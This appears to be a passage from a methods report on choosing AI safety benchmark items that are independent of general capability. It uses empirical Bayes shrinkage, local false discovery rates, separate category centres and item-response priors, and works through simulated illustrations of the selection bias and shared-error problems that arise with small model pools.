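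Shrinking the estimates can still change which items are kept. Suppose the builder keeps the items whose corrected loadings lie between −0.10 and 0.10. In the illustration, these are about 114 items with original estimates between about −0.69 and −0.19. Their true loadings average 0.05, and about 45% are flat, compared with 26% in the original band. If the items correlate with one another at 0.10, as before, their total score would correlate with capability at about 0.14 instead of 0.56. This is a large improvement, but the builder would have to publish a "flat" benchmark of items whose estimated loadings average about −0.32, and trust the correction enough to expect them to average 0.05 on new models.

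Shrinkage can change the order of the items when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one item has an estimate of −0.05 from 20 models and another has 0.05 from 50 models, perhaps because the scorer returned valid results for more models on the second item. The corrected loadings are 0.16 and 0.14, so the item with the higher estimate is expected to depend less on capability. Stephens's method accounts for differences in noise automatically. In one of his simulations, half the measurements had ten times the standard error of the others. Adding these noisy measurements worsened the error rates that older methods gave for the precise ones, but did not affect the rates from his method. He warns that the method assumes the size of an effect is unrelated to the noise in its estimate. That assumption may not hold for benchmark items.

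A builder can also keep the items whose probability of being flat, which is one minus the local false discovery rate, exceeds a threshold. If the probabilities are right, a threshold of 50% guarantees that fewer than half of the kept items are false flats on average.

With the illustration's 20 models, the rule keeps nothing, because even the most favourable estimate, −0.44, gives a probability of only 48%. At that estimate, the plausible true loadings still have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is wider than the margin. Lowering the threshold to 40% keeps almost exactly the items from the shifted band, about 114 of them. The next table shows the results for larger pools at the 50% threshold.

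| Models | Highest possible probability of being flat | Items kept | False flat proportion | False flat proportion with the original band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% | 0 | – | 74% |
| 50 | 60% | 160 | 43% | 59% |
| 100 | 73% | 230 | 36% | 45% |
| 200 | 86% | 255 | 28% | 32% |

With about 24 models, an item with the ideal estimate could reach 50%. The pool would need about 250 models for any item to reach 90%. The rule helps most with medium-sized pools. With 200 models, the estimates are precise enough that the original band does almost as well.

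### Separate centres for different kinds of item

Shrinking every estimate toward a single centre is wrong when the candidate items come from sources with different average loadings. In the earlier example, two benchmarks have average loadings of zero and 0.60. The straight-line rule with one centre gives every item with an estimate of zero a corrected loading of 0.09. With separate centres, the corrected loading for such an item is zero in the first benchmark and 0.36 in the second, and its probability of being flat is 48% and 5% respectively.

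*Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends Tweedie's formula to this situation by replacing the density of all the estimates with the density among items that share the same known characteristics, such as source benchmark or category of harm.

Real benchmarks probably need different centres. Ai2 reports correlations between whole-benchmark scores and its general reasoning dimension that range from −0.16 for StrongReject, a test of jailbreak resistance, to 0.46 for XSTest, with more extreme values for BBQ and WMDP. These are not average item loadings, but benchmarks that differ this much are unlikely to have the same average loading.

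The builder has to decide how finely to divide the items. The HarmBench audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared two groupings by how well each predicted models' results on responses left out of the fit. Three groups (direct requests, requests with added context, and copyright requests) had an error score of 0.258, where lower is better. HarmBench's seven harm categories scored 0.255, and the best model with a single dimension scored 0.322. Seven groups were hardly better than three, and some of the seven are very small, with only 22 items in the smallest.

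With 22 items and 20 models, a category's average estimated loading would have a standard error of about 0.07 even if the items' errors were independent. The estimated variance of its true loadings would have a standard error of about 0.03, while the variance itself is 0.04 in the illustration. A sensible compromise is to estimate one spread from all the candidates, give each category its own centre, and shrink the centres of small categories toward the overall average. The builder should also fix the categories before looking at the loadings. Otherwise, a grouping that happens to put low estimates together would lower their centre and bring back the selection bias.

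### Loadings that aren't normally distributed

The probability that an item is flat depends on the whole distribution of true loadings, not just its mean and standard deviation. Suppose the illustration is changed so that a quarter of the items have true loadings centred on zero and the rest have true loadings centred on 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. The overall mean is still 0.30 and the overall standard deviation still 0.20, but an item with an estimate of zero now has a 37% chance of being flat instead of 27%, and the probability peaks at about 58% instead of 48%. About 175 items, those with estimates below roughly −0.14, would now pass the 50% threshold, whereas none pass it in the original illustration.

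A builder would have trouble telling the two cases apart. In the variant, the distribution of estimates is slightly lopsided, with a skewness of about −0.19. The standard error of the skewness is 0.05 with 2,000 independent estimates, so the difference would be detectable, but it rises to 0.14 with 300 candidates, where the difference could easily be chance.

Flexible methods that let the data determine the distribution have a different problem. The most flexible, the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate, always puts all the true values on a limited number of separate points. Stephens notes that it may estimate individual effects well but not describe their uncertainty adequately. This is a serious weakness for a rule with a sharp margin, because a point at 0.09 counts as flat and a point at 0.11 doesn't. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* argues more generally that the choice between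 this method and a smooth prior has measurable consequences. A builder who reports probabilities should therefore compute them under at least two distributions and show all the results.

### Priors in item-response models

Researchers who fit item-response models to small pools already shrink their estimates with priors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on each item's discrimination and a normal prior on its intercept, which reflects how easy the item is. These priors made the top items' discrimination hold up much better on other models.

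A log-normal variable is one whose logarithm is normally distributed, so it is always positive. This suits the researchers' purpose because they scored every benchmark so that higher means better, and they wanted a short test that reproduces the full score. For that aim, items on which weaker models tend to do better are mostly a nuisance.

A log-normal prior on discrimination wouldn't suit a builder who fitted an item response model with capability as the ability and used the discrimination to decide which items are flat. The prior allows only positive values, so no item could be perfectly flat, and an item that capable models fail more often would appear to have a weak positive relation to capability. In an invented example, a log-normal prior with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale gives a discrimination below 0.1 a probability of about two in a million.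 When few AI models are tested, such a prior can easily outweigh the data, and nearly every item would seem to depend on capability.

A builder needs a prior that allows zero and negative values but doesn't centre on zero by default. One option is to give each item its own coefficient on the capability score, with a normal prior whose mean and spread the program estimates from all the candidates. This does the steps above in a single fit. The builder would still need to convert the coefficients to loadings before applying the margin.

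### The claim that Bayesian estimates need no correction

Many statisticians hold that a Bayesian estimate is unaffected by selection. They argue that once the builder has seen an item's results, the range of plausible loadings depends only on those results and the prior, even if the builder would have dropped the item had the results been different. In Senn's simulation of drug effects, the selected drugs and the random ones followed the same line, which is consistent with this view.

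*Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2022) explains when the claim holds, using a distinction from Daniel Yekutieli. In one setting, both the true value and the data are redrawn until a case passes the selection. True values that are likely to pass then become more common among the selected cases, which exactly cancels the distortion that selection causes in the data. In the other setting, the true value stays fixed and only the data are redrawn until the case passes. The distortion then remains, and the analyst has to divide the likelihood by the probability that a case with that true value would pass.

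They tested both settings with 1,000 true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, each measured with an error variance of 1. In each run, they selected the largest measurement and computed a 95% interval for its true value. When they drew new true values in each of 50,000 runs, the uncorrected interval contained the true value 33% of the time. The empirical Bayes interval contained it 94.9% of the time and was narrower on average (2.80 against 3.92).

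They then kept the same 1,000 true values for 20,000 runs. The empirical Bayes intervals contained the selected true value 97.6% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. They also looked only at runs that selected one particular true value. In a version that added random noise to the data before selecting, the empirical Bayes estimates were no longer centred on that value. Intervals from an independent part of the data, created much as data thinning creates its two parts, covered the value 95% of the time.

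The builder's prompts are fixed, but the 2,000 items together behave much like draws from a population. Shrinkage can therefore give an accurate average loading for the kept items even if the corrected loading of each item is wrong. In the illustration, an item with a true loading of 0.30 gets a corrected loading of about 0.19 on average when it passes the screen, and an item with a true loading of zero gets about 0.18. The underestimates and overestimates cancel out over the 320 kept items, but the builder can't tell a user which error applies to a given item.

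The claim also depends on the prior having the right shape. In another simulation, García Rasines and Young set 900 of the 1,000 true values to exactly zero and drew the rest from a normal distribution, but still used a normal prior for all of them. When the selected value was nonzero, the empirical Bayes interval excluded zero in at most 0.6% of runs, while intervals from an independent part of the data excluded it in 5.7% to 23%, depending on the amount of added noise. If a benchmark builder's candidate items were mostly flat, with a few that depend strongly on capability, a normal prior would likewise pull the estimates for those few too close to the flat majority.

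### The centre comes from the same models

Shrunken estimates also still contain the error that items share because the same models answered them. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes that Efron's method assumes independent estimates, and Stephens says the same assumption in his own method is one of the harder ones to relax.

In the earlier example of shared error, half the items have a safety loading of 0.5 and half have none, and the safety trait correlates with capability within the pool by chance. The next table applies the five steps to that example, using the original keep band.

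| Chance correlation in the pool | Centre the builder estimates | Kept items' average loading after shrinkage | Kept items' average true loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| +0.3 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

As the chance correlation changes, the corrected figure moves in the opposite direction from the kept items' true average. When the correlation is negative, the safety items' lower estimates reduce the builder's centre and therefore the corrected loadings, while the true average rises. All three corrected figures are still much closer to the truth than the original estimates, which average about 0.01 in every case.

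Separate centres make this worse. If the builder gave the safety items their own centre in the pool with a correlation of −0.3, that centre would be 0.15 instead of the true 0.30, and the kept safety items would get corrected loadings averaging 0.11, while their true loadings average 0.23.

The shifted band is the most sensitive to a chance correlation, because it selects items far from the centre. If that correlation is −0.3, keeping items with corrected loadings between −0.10 and 0.10 would leave the builder with about 300 items, whose true loadings average 0.10 and not the 0.04 that the corrected figures indicate. If it is +0.3, the same rule would leave about 28 items, of which only about four would measure the safety trait at all. Adding candidate items wouldn't help in either case, and the builder could detect the error only by estimating the centre from other models.
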